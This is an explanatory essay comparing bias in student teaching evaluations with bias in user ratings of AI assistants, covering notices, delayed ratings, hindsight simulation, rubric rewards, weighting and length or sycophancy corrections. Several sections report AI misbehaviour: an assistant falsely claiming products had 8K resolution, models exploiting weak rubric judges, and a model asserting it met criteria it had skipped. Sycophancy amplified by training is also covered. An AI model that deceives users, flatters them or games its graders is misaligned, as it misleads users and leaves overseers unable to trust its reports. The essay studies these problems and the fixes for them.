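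Peterson and colleagues tested a simpler remedy by adding a paragraph to the evaluation form. In four large introductory courses at Iowa State University, two taught by women and two by men, they randomly gave students either the usual form or the one with the added paragraph. The paragraph explained that women and instructors of colour get lower ratings than white men even when the teaching is no different, and asked students to resist stereotypes and concentrate on the content of the course.

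Students who saw the notice rated the two women 0.41 points higher overall on a five-point scale, and 0.30 points higher for effectiveness. Ratings of the two men hardly changed. But Peterson and colleagues analysed the men and women separately, and comparing them directly gives weaker evidence of a difference. The notice raised the women's overall ratings by 0.37 points more than the men's, with a standard error of about 0.24, so we can't rule out that it makes students kinder to everyone. Peterson and colleagues also warn that students may have overcompensated, and that the effect could fade if every form carried the same text.

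In *Reducing discrimination in the field*, Boring and Philippe (2021) compared two kinds of warning at a French university with seven campuses. On three campuses, students got an email asking them not to let an instructor's gender, age or ethnicity influence their ratings. On two others, the email also described a study of earlier students at the same university, who had rated female instructors lower although those instructors' students did equally well in final exams. It added that male students had been especially biased. Students on the last two campuses got no email.

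The plain request had no significant effect. The email with evidence raised women's ratings by about 0.30 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.52) and cut the gap between men and women from 0.19 points to 0.10, while the gap on the campuses without emails grew. Only half the students on each treated campus received the email, but ratings by the other half changed too, probably because students discussed it. The Iowa notice also presented bias as a fact, and it too seemed to work. However, the email with evidence was longer and more striking than the plain request, and only two campuses received it, so local events could have influenced the result.

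Boring and Philippe also found that the email seemed to raise ratings most for women whose students had learned more. This suggests that the ratings became more accurate, not just more generous to women.

A developer could try a similar notice before asking users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, for instance telling them that people in past tests preferred replies that agreed with them, even when the replies were wrong. To test the notice, the developer should show it to a random half of volunteers and have them all rate replies to questions with known answers. The notice works if it widens the difference in approval between correct and incorrect replies. If approval falls equally for correct and incorrect replies that agree with the user, users have only learned to distrust agreement, even when they are right.

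Such a notice may be less effective than the French email. Students know whether their instructor is a woman, so they know when to correct themselves, but users often can't tell when a model's agreement is undeserved.

### Asking again later

Universities could instead ask about a course after students have had to use what it taught. Delay alone may change the ratings very little. J. U. Overall and Herbert Marsh reported in 1980 that classes' average ratings at the end of a course correlated at about 0.83 with ratings from the same students at least a year after graduation. Defenders of course evaluations infer that students don't regret their judgements later. The correlation could equally mean that first impressions last, because graduates rarely find out what another instructor would have taught them. It would be better to ask students about their calculus course while they are taking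 mechanics and discovering which topics they have to relearn.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that can collect two ratings of the same reply from an AI assistant. The user gives the first rating after a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. If the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the old exchange and asks for a new rating. For instance, a booking confirmation can trigger a question about last week's travel advice.

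Eight people used the extension for two weeks. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of these 71 and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. With so few people, the results are only suggestive, and trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045). One participant also said that the repeated surveys had made her more critical of the assistant, so the surveys themselves may have caused some of the decline.

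A much larger trial shows why later ratings need a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Those who had followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't.

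These answers alone could mislead a developer into thinking that the advice had helped. Well-being at the follow-up was no better among people who had received personal advice than among those who had talked about hobbies, and people in the hobby group who followed suggestions also rated them about a point higher than those who didn't. This bias remained even though waiting had removed the first impression, perhaps because people who act on advice are more motivated or like to think that their effort was worthwhile.

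Asking users again later can still reveal that a pleasant effect was temporary. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users put them in a slightly better mood than one that avoided it. Immediate ratings would have captured mostly this mood difference, but it shrank over repeated sessions, and users' psychosocial health did not improve.

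Some people don't answer when they are surveyed again later. Luettgau and colleagues recruited from a paid research panel and kept about 95% of their participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 37% of users of the chatbot service Character.AI (439 of 1,182) answered a second survey about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 108 no longer used chatbots. A follow-up question inside the app would have missed these people, who may have had the most to say about why they left.

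### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, looked for a way to get the benefits of a later rating without the wait. Their argument starts with what a user is doing when rating advice on the spot, which is predicting how a decision will turn out. Let U be the value of the outcome to the user. Simplified, the two kinds of rating are

immediate rating = average of U over what the user now believes

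hindsight rating = average of U over how things really are

The assistant's words shape the user's beliefs, so training on immediate ratings can reward it for making the user too optimistic. A hindsight rating, given after the user has seen the outcome, also reflects facts that the assistant's words can't change, such as whether a television has the right resolution. Those words can affect the hindsight rating only by changing what the user decides to do.

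In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a language model generates the likely result. An evaluator who has seen the result then judges the conversation. The model that generates the result should not see the assistant's reply, so that a persuasive reply can't influence the result.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop. The assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. A larger language model played both the customers and the evaluators. When the researchers trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers'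 score fell below zero. In one case the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none of the three did. When the researchers trained it on ratings given with hindsight, both satisfaction and the score rose.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with the two trained assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
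| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shoppers were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they found out what they had bought, so collecting more ratings before then would only have given a more precise estimate of a difference near zero.

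The shop was an unusually easy case, because the result could be looked up in the product table. It is much harder to simulate whether someone will be happy in a new career. Liang and colleagues argue that a mistaken simulation still gives the assistant no reason to deceive, since the mistakes don't depend on what it says. They are right about deception, but the assistant could still learn to steer users towards decisions whose results the simulator overrates. The trained assistants were also small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, training on hindsight in the shop improved their results on separate tests of truthfulness, which suggests that what they learned also applies outside the shop.

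### Whether to sign a lease

Suppose a user finds a flat they love, shows an assistant the lease and asks whether to sign. The lease makes a tenant who leaves early pay the rent for the whole year. One reply calls the terms standard and congratulates the user. Another points out the clause and suggests negotiating it.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right after a reply mostly records relief or disappointment. Suppose a user is deciding whether to sign a lease and, with invented numbers, a good tenancy is worth 1, a bad one is worth −2, and the true chance of a good one is 60%. Signing is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, slightly worse than walking away. If a cheerful reply convinces the user that the chance is 90%, signing seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the user gives the reply a thumbs-up.

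A specific question can do better if it tests what the user understood. If asked "Was the advice thorough?", users may say yes out of the same relief that leads them to give a thumbs-up. The developer could instead ask "What would you owe if you moved out after six months?" and check the answer against the lease. Users who read only the cheerful reply will often get this wrong. But the question works only because someone already knew that leaving early was the important issue.

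A month later, the developer can ask whether the user signed the lease and whether anything in it has surprised them. The answers could reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, such as a fee for the lift. They would miss most of the harm from the early-exit clause, since few tenants leave in the first month. Users who didn't sign can't say how the tenancy would have gone, so an assistant that talked everyone out of signing would receive few complaints.

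| | Immediate thumb | Specific question | Question after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly reveals | Whether the user liked the reply | Whether the user understood a known risk | Whether the user signed, and early surprises |
| Mainly misses | Risks the user hasn't noticed | Risks the developer hasn't thought of | Late problems and missed opportunities |
| Likely response | About 0.1% of replies, if thumbs are as rare as Meta's hearts | Unknown, and it interrupts the user | Perhaps a third of volunteers, and most of a paid panel |
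| Delay | Seconds | A minute or two | A month |

Few users leave thumbs ratings, partly because nobody asks them to. A developer could get more answers from a random sample of users by inviting them to join a follow-up study than by waiting for them to leave ratings unprompted, although people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

The later answers would also be noisier, because many tenants with a bad lease have no trouble in the first month. If 12% of users who got the cheerful reply reported a costly surprise, compared with 2% of the others, the developer would need about 100 answers for each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 37% response rate, that would take roughly 270 invitations for each reply. Accepting more noise to reduce bias makes sense for a large developer, because it can collect enough answers to average out the noise, whereas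 more answers wouldn't remove the bias.

### Separating the teacher from the grader

If instructors don't mark their own students, they can't use generous grades to raise their ratings. The Air Force Academy's shared marking of calculus exams already had this advantage. Teachers at a university like Bocconi, who usually marked their own classes, could exchange papers so that leniency would benefit a colleague's students instead.

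Having someone other than the instructor assign grades directly targets one source of bias in ratings, and it works even if students keep rewarding high grades. But instructors can still drill their classes for a common exam, as the calculus professors may have done, and students can still blame their instructor for a low grade that someone else gave them.

An assistant that helps with an essay and then judges it does both jobs. A developer could give the judging to a separate model that never trains on thumbs ratings, or exclude conversations in which users ask for a verdict on their own work from thumbs training. Users might still blame the helping model for the other model's criticism, so the developer would need to test whether the split changes their ratings. The split also has no obvious use in the lease example, where the verdict is the help the user wants.

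### Observers, experts and written rubrics

Colleagues or trained observers who sit in on a class don't receive a grade from the instructor, so lenient grading can't win them over. They do disagree a lot. In John Centra's 1975 study of classroom visits, two colleagues' ratings of the same instructor correlated at only about 0.26 on average. If r is the correlation between two observers, the reliability of an average over k observers, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another k, is

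k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If different observers' ratings correlate at 0.26, averaging three observers gives a reliability of 0.51, and it takes seven to pass 0.7. In a 2013 study of schoolteachers, Andrew Ho and Thomas Kane found that adding a second observer improves reliability more than having the same observer watch another lesson. Training can also help observers agree. These measures reduce noise, but observers who agree may share a bias. The professionals who heard Dr. Fox, for example, mostly agreed that he was interesting and well organised.

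Expert raters do the same job for AI. They can catch mistakes a user would miss, and they have no personal stake in hearing that they are right. But a lawyer reading the lease conversation wouldn't know that the tenant expects to move in six months unless the tenant had said so. Experts are also too expensive to read more than a small share of replies, so developers often have them write down their standards for a model to apply.

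Luettgau and colleagues did this to screen their advice for harm. Clinicians, career coaches and counsellors wrote scoring rubrics and graded sample replies, and the researchers trained a small model to predict the grades. It chose the right level on a five-level harm scale 70% of the time. A version that only separated safe from harmful advice was right 96% of the time, but its two categories left out the middle level, which presumably contained many of the hardest cases.

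Rubrics can also serve as the reward in training. For each prompt, the developer lists criteria that a good reply should meet, each with a weight w, and a model acting as judge marks each one as met (g = 1) or not (g = 0). If all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ w g / Σ w

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is the AI version of replacing an overall score with specific questions, and researchers have tested it much more directly than universities have tested their version. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. They then compared the judge's marks with those of three stronger models.

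Before training, the weak judge agreed with the three models on 76% to 82% of criteria, but training favoured replies that exploited its mistakes. Early in medical training, all three models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge had typically given credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a point that the reply didn't quite make.

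Using a stronger judge in training did not solve every problem. Three models compared answers from before and after medical training with a strong judge. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

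A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The total score therefore rose by roughly 13 points even though replies got slightly worse at avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. All the judges were AI models. Patients or doctors might value completeness more, but they would be unlikely to welcome the loss of accuracy.

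A model can also learn to sway the judge by praising its own replies. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in rubric training increasingly claimed that its replies met the criteria, even when it had left out a requested explanation. Similarly, an instructor whose evaluation form had a question about clear aims could announce each week that the lecture's aims were clear. To correct for the model's claims, the researchers regraded its replies with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each point of content. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to prevent the problem by simulating how a model might exploit a rubric and repairing the weaknesses before training begins.

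That still requires someone to anticipate the fault, whereas a tenant asked a month later only needs to have encountered it.

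## Correcting ratings for missing raters and known influences

A university or developer that can't collect better ratings may be able to correct the ones it has. It can give more weight to ratings from the kinds of people who seldom respond, or estimate how much a generous grade or a long reply adds to a rating and subtract that amount. Both methods need information beyond the ratings themselves.

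### Students who don't respond

*Measuring teaching quality in higher education* (Goos and Salomons, 2016) studied 3,329 courses at a large European university. On average, 45% of the students in a course filled in the online form. Students with higher grades were more likely to respond and gave higher ratings. A university can correct for this because it knows everyone's grades. But it has no record of how motivated each student was, and motivation may also affect whether students respond and how they rate.

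To estimate the effect of such unrecorded traits, Goos and Salomons used a Heckman selection model, which consists of two equations fitted together. In simplified form, a student responds if

X b₁ + e₁ ≥ 0

and would give the rating

X b₂ + e₂

Here X stands for recorded characteristics such as grades, the b's are their effects, and e₁ and e₂ cover everything unrecorded. If e₁ and e₂ are positively correlated, students who are inclined to respond also tend to rate generously, so the average of the completed forms is too high.

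Estimating that correlation requires a variable that affects whether students respond but not what they think of the course. Goos and Salomons used the semester in which a course was taught, because the university asked about first-semester courses during the second semester but about second-semester courses during the summer, when fewer students replied. If the smaller group who reply in summer give higher ratings to otherwise similar courses, the model's estimates imply that students who never reply would have given lower ones.

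In one study of student course evaluations, non-response raised the average rating by an estimated 0.13 points on a six-point scale, or 28% of the standard deviation between courses. Unrecorded traits accounted for 63% of this bias, so adjusting for grades and other recorded characteristics would leave most of it.

The rankings changed less than that may suggest. Goos and Salomons re-ranked the courses, assuming that the bias shrinks steadily as the response rate rises. Courses in the quarter with the lowest response rates fell by 111 places on average, and those in the highest quarter rose by 119, each about 3% of the full ranking. Courses in the middle, where many had nearly the same score, moved most, so they suggest using ratings only to identify the best and worst 10%.

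The estimate also depends on the semester not affecting students' opinions. If departments taught their harder courses in the second semester, the model would count a difference between courses as a difference between respondents. Goos and Salomons doubt that many administrators will adopt such a method. They recommend raising response rates, or having students agree at enrolment to fill in a form whenever the university randomly selects them. Even a small random sample would avoid the bias if nearly everyone in it responded.

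### Which AI replies get rated

Users of AI assistants rate a far smaller share of replies than students do of courses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. The 372 programmers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages but left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 replies, or 0.6%. One reason may be that users see no benefit in rating. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a usability study with eBay users and staff, found that feedback features often didn't mention any benefit to the user and rarely included a thank-you.

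Which conversations attract ratings seems to depend on the product. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. Programmers mostly reacted when something went wrong. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of the programmers' messages, and it labelled about 7% as negative and 1% as positive. Programmers can leave once their code works, but they have to write again if it fails. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two public collections of chats, where users often gave negative feedback in later messages and seldom gave positive feedback. A developer therefore can't assume that missing ratings bias the average upwards, as they did at the European university.

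Reading users' messages gave Nam and colleagues a signal on about 8% of messages, over 13 times as many as thumbs ratings did. But the other 92% still have no signal or a neutral one, and they may differ from the 8% in the same ways that messages without thumbs ratings differ from those with them.

Silence causes another problem if the developer treats it as a negative rating, as Han and colleagues did. Their reward model learned to predict roughly

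chance of a heart = chance the user is pleased × chance a pleased user leaves a heart

Suppose a plain answer pleases 90% of users, and 0.1% of the pleased users leave a heart. A chatty answer pleases 60%, but 0.3% of the pleased users leave one. The chatty answer scores higher even though it pleases fewer people, because it gets hearts from twice as many users (0.18% against 0.09%).

Refusals are an extreme case, because users seldom give hearts to replies that turn them down. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Filtering the misleading examples out of the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

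### Weighting the ratings that arrive

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for groups that respond at different rates. If only 1% of a group responds, each response stands for 100 members of that group. In this invented example, users with coding questions rate less often than users who want help with personal writing:

| | Coding | Personal writing |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
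| Replies that satisfy the user | 60% | 90% |
| Replies that users rate | 1% | 5% |
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 450 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 50 |

Of the 600 ratings, 510 (85%) are positive, but the assistant satisfied only 75% of users. To correct the figure, the developer weights each coding rating by 1/0.01 = 100 and each writing rating by 1/0.05 = 20. The positive ratings then add up to 6,000 + 9,000 = 15,000 out of 20,000, or 75%.

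This works because, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate. Suppose instead that 1% of satisfied coding users rate the reply, but 4% of dissatisfied ones do. The developer gets 60 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, so only 27% of the coding ratings are positive. The response rate is 2.2%, so the method multiplies every coding rating, positive or negative, by 1/0.022, and the positive share stays at 27%.

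To do better, the developer has to know how much more likely dissatisfied users are to rate. Call this ratio κ, and let q be the true share of satisfied users. Then

q / (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

With 60 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, q is 27% if κ is 1, 43% if κ is 2, 60% if κ is 4 and 75% if κ is 8. All four pairs of values fit the data perfectly, and collecting more of these ratings would not show which pair is right.

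Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested several corrections on simulated feedback. They used a public dataset of replies scored by GPT-4, counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as good, and simulated users who rated some topics more than others. When only the topic affected who rated, inverse-probability weighting estimated the share of good replies with an error of 0.2 percentage points. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied users, with the ratio varying by topic. The true share of good replies was 62.5%, but only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive, and weighting raised that figure to just 37.9%.

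Their own method starts with a rough guess about how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. Its estimate of 54.8% was much closer to the truth, but the interval, from 37.6% to 72.0%, is too wide to compare two similar versions of an assistant. The guess also happened to suit the test, because it centred the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, the midpoint of the range in the simulation. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than anyone else, the method was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected ratings.

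A developer can't get κ from its feedback channel, although Morandi and Viswanathan say that the channel provides the necessary figures. The developer can count how many thumbs-down arrive for each thumbs-up, but in the coding example that ratio is 2.7, while κ is 4. To find κ, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and get answers from nearly all of them.

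Ranking versions is easier than measuring satisfaction. If κ is the same for every version and they all receive the same mix of questions, the uncorrected ratings rank the versions correctly, because the formula multiplies all their odds by the same number. The ranking can be wrong if a new version changes who rates, for example by ending each reply with a friendly remark that invites a thumbs-up.

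### Giving some raters more weight

A developer could also give more weight to people who judge replies well. If raters judge independently, the most accurate way to combine their yes-or-no votes is to weight each vote by log( a / (1 − a) ), where a is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of five raters who are each right 60% of the time and get 0.41 each.

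To estimate a, the developer needs each person to judge replies whose quality is already known. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used answers with deliberate flaws to compare crowdworkers, experts and language models as judges. A developer can test paid raters this way, but it will seldom have enough ratings from ordinary users. Google's 372 programmers left roughly one rating for every two people in nine weeks. The weights also don't help when many raters share a misconception and approve the same wrong answer, because the formula assumes that their errors are independent.

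Universities could give more weight to ratings from stronger students, since ratings at Bocconi were less misleading in classes with many strong students. But in the medical-school trial, the stronger students felt they had learned more from active sessions that barely raised their scores. The weighting would also change which teaching earns a high rating, because instructors could neglect weaker students without lowering their rating much.

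### Washington's adjusted medians

The research by Greenwald and Gillmore on lenient grading led the University of Washington to adjust its ratings for three things that instructors might not deserve credit or blame for. These are the grade students expect compared with their other courses (RG, from 1 for much lower to 7 for much higher), the natural logarithm of class size (LS), and the percentage of students who are not taking the course to meet a programme or distribution requirement (ER). Using more than 25,000 classes, the university arrived at this formula for ratings of the course as a whole:

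adjusted median = median − [ 2.487 + 0.003292 ER − 0.143 LS + 0.337 RG − 3.8829 ]

The first four terms in the brackets predict the median for a class of that kind. Subtracting 3.8829, which is close to the prediction for a typical class, leaves the advantage or disadvantage that the formula removes. A class of ten students loses 0.14 points and a class of a hundred gains 0.19.

The adjustment can reverse the order of two classes. In this example, both classes are typical in size and in students' reasons for enrolling, so only the relative grade affects the adjustment.

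| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw median | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Relative grade | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Adjustment | −0.23 | +0.28 |
| Adjusted median | 3.97 | 4.28 |

The university's description of the method is undated and in the present tense, so it's unclear whether reports still include the adjustment.

The three variables explain 20% of the variation in ratings, and the adjusted and raw medians correlate at 0.89. The second figure follows from the first, because what remains after a regression explains 20% of the variation must correlate with the original at √(1 − 0.20). The correlation is therefore not evidence that the adjustment is safe. To find out whether the adjustment makes ratings more accurate, the university would have to check whether adjusted medians track learning better than raw ones. It says only that it feels the adjusted medians will improve accuracy overall, though not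 in every class.

### Subtracting good teaching by mistake

The main objection to adjusting ratings for grades, which the University of Washington acknowledges, is that good teaching may have raised the grades. If so, the adjustment takes credit away from teachers who deserve it.

How much this matters depends on how strongly teaching affects grades. Suppose that teaching quality T and leniency L vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that

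rating = T + 0.5 L

grade = k T + L

where k is the effect of good teaching on grades. The raw rating correlates with teaching quality at 1/√1.25, or 0.89. A regression finds the average link between ratings and grades and subtracts all of it, after which the correlation is 1/√(1 + k²). If k is 0.2, the adjustment raises the correlation to 0.98. If k is 1, it lowers the correlation to 0.71. In that case the regression subtracts 0.75 times the grade and leaves 0.25 T − 0.25 L, so the adjusted rating punishes leniency as much as it rewards teaching. The break-even point in this example is a k of 0.5.

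The right adjustment would subtract only 0.5 L, the part that leniency causes, but the university observes grades, not leniency. If classes took a common exam, the university could predict each class's grades from its exam scores and treat only the excess over the prediction as leniency. At the Air Force Academy, where professors share the marking of calculus exams, there would be hardly any excess to remove. Adjusting for the whole grade there would penalise professors whose students had done well in calculus.

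### Length and style in AI rankings

Researchers who rank AI models use the same kind of regression to remove the advantage of long or heavily formatted replies. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Their formula for the chance that the model wins is

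P(win) = σ( θ + φ tanh(d / s) + ψ γ )

where θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh levels off, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows. The last term allows for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if its replies were as long as the baseline's.

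The correction was tested by telling models to be brief or detailed. The table gives the results for one version of GPT-4, which was also the baseline.

| Instruction | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Across the models tested, the correction reduced the relative variation between the three instructions from 25% to 10%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Arena's users may favour long replies too, so a closer match with their votes is limited evidence that the corrected scores reflect quality.

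Chatbot Arena's operators then corrected their own ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated the chance that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁ z₁ + γ₂ z₂ + γ₃ z₃ + γ₄ z₄ )

The β's measure the strength of the models, the z's are the differences between the two replies in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ's are the effects of those differences. The length difference is divided by the combined length of the replies, so a gap of 20 tokens (pieces of words) counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520.

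Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. These changes show how much style had affected the ranking, but not that the new order is better. Li and colleagues note that a reply may be long because it includes its reasoning, which can also make it more accurate. In that case, the correction removes some credit for accuracy, just as Washington's may remove credit for teaching.

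A developer can build a similar correction into a reward model by giving it two outputs:

r = r_quality + r_length

One method trains a reward model with two outputs, r_quality and r_length, and fits their sum to people's choices. It trains r_length to follow length and r_quality to be uncorrelated with it, then discards r_length and uses only r_quality as the reward. A weakness is that r_quality can't include any benefit that always comes with extra length.

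### A penalty for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a penalty meant to stop training from making an assistant more sycophantic. They subtract it only when the user holds a false belief and the reply endorses it:

corrected reward = r − λ A F

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and F is 1 if the user's belief is false. In tests, public reward models gave agreeing replies a higher average score than corrections for about 30% to 40% of prompts with a false belief.

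For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

λ = max( 0, β log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

Here β is the drift penalty from the earlier training formula, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the old version's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its other replies. Suppose β is 0.1, all agreeing replies score 0.6 and all corrections score 0.5. Then λ is 0.1, the gap between the two scores. If the old version agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, training without the λ penalty would raise that to 54%. Training with it would keep the rate at 30%, so the penalty prevents new sycophancy but doesn't remove what the old version already had.

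Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the trained assistant as little as possible, in terms of KL divergence, but they did not train a model with it. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) had already tested a simpler version that penalises sycophancy whether or not the user is wrong. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that detects sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. A model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, after the user had said they liked the poem, disliked it or neither. When the researchers chose the comment with the highest original reward, the comments depended more on the user's opinion as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, they depended on it less. The researchers did not measure whether the penalty made the comments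 worse in other ways.

A penalty on all agreement can also discourage the assistant from telling users they are right, depending on how the developer sets its size. In the earlier example, agreeing gained 14 points when the user was right and 4 when the user was wrong, because agreement itself was worth 9 points and correctness 5. Subtracting 9 points from every agreeing reply leaves agreement 5 points ahead when the user is right and 5 points behind when the user is wrong, which is what the developer wants. But if users are right 90% of the time, the average advantage of agreement in ordinary data is 13 points. Subtracting all 13 would leave agreement only 1 point ahead when the user is right. With a slightly larger penalty, the assistant would score higher by contradicting users who are right.

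Limiting the penalty to false beliefs avoids this only if the developer can identify them. Suppose users are wrong in 10% of conversations, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the rest. Correct flags and mistaken flags then each make up 9% of all conversations, so the user is right in half of the conversations where the penalty applies. If the detector were much more accurate, the developer could probably use it to reward correct replies directly. An agreement penalty is most useful when the developer can recognise common misconceptions but can't check whole replies.

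### Biases that vary from place to place

All these corrections assume that an influence is about as strong in the next class or conversation as it was in the data. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016) argue that this assumption fails for gender. They conclude that universities can't adjust for gender bias because it depends on too many factors.

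Their main evidence is 23,001 evaluations of 379 instructors at a French university, where first-year students took six compulsory courses and couldn't choose their instructors. Male instructors received higher ratings, although their students did slightly worse in final exams that other people marked anonymously. The correlation between an instructor being male and being rated highly was 0.09 overall and 0.15 among male students. Female students rated male and female instructors about the same.

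They also reanalysed an American experiment in which two teaching assistants on an online course each taught one group under a male name and another under a female name. Female students rated the supposedly male assistants 0.79 points higher overall on a five-point scale, compared with 0.17 points higher among male students. A correction based on the French results would therefore adjust the wrong students' ratings the most in the American course.

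The evidence that the bias varies is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 43 students rated the American assistants, and neither the 0.79 nor the 0.17 was statistically significant. In France, the correlation ranged from 0.04 in political science to 0.11 in history, but with about 140 to 230 sections per subject, chance could easily produce differences of that size. The contrast between male and female students in France is more convincing. It means adding a fixed amount to every woman's score would overcorrect in classes with mostly female students and undercorrect in classes with mostly male ones.

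A university could calculate separate corrections for each subject and mix of students, but it would soon have too little data for each one. Only about 22 women taught history in the French study, and about 13 taught political institutions. Even a correction that was right on average could be wrong for an individual woman being considered for promotion.

Developers face similar variation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a far stronger preference for agreement with wrong moral claims in Chatbot Arena than in their other two collections. A penalty that suited Chatbot Arena would be much too large for the others. But a developer can run experiments with thousands of users on each kind of question, so variation makes correction more expensive but still feasible. An error in correcting one reply's rating also matters less than an error in correcting one instructor's, which can affect that person's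 career.

### When models train against a correction

A correction can also stop working because the rated party adapts to it. Dubois and colleagues warn that a feature such as length may predict people's preferences at first, but predict them less well once developers optimise for the score. Their correction, the length-controlled win rate, could still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long the researchers told it to make its replies.

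Dubois and colleagues also foresaw that a model could exploit the correction by cutting its replies short on prompts it handled badly. The formula would then attribute the model's losses to length and restore the lost points. They limited how much the formula could attribute to length, so that it attributes poor results to the model first.

A correction also covers only the influences that someone has thought to include. Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, had already adjusted for length and formatting when it noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive. It added emoji and tone to the formula, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking. Very positive replies had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative replies had also beaten neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. Correcting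 for tone as if it were only style removes credit from replies that did what the user wanted.

On a public ranking, a missed influence gives some models a higher place than they deserve until someone notices. In training, the reward model scores every reply, so a missed influence shapes the assistant's behaviour from the start. If the correction removes the reward for length but not for a confident tone, training will favour confident-sounding replies. The estimated effects may also stop applying as replies change. A developer that measured the effect of length on replies of 200 to 400 words knows little about its effect at 1,500 words.

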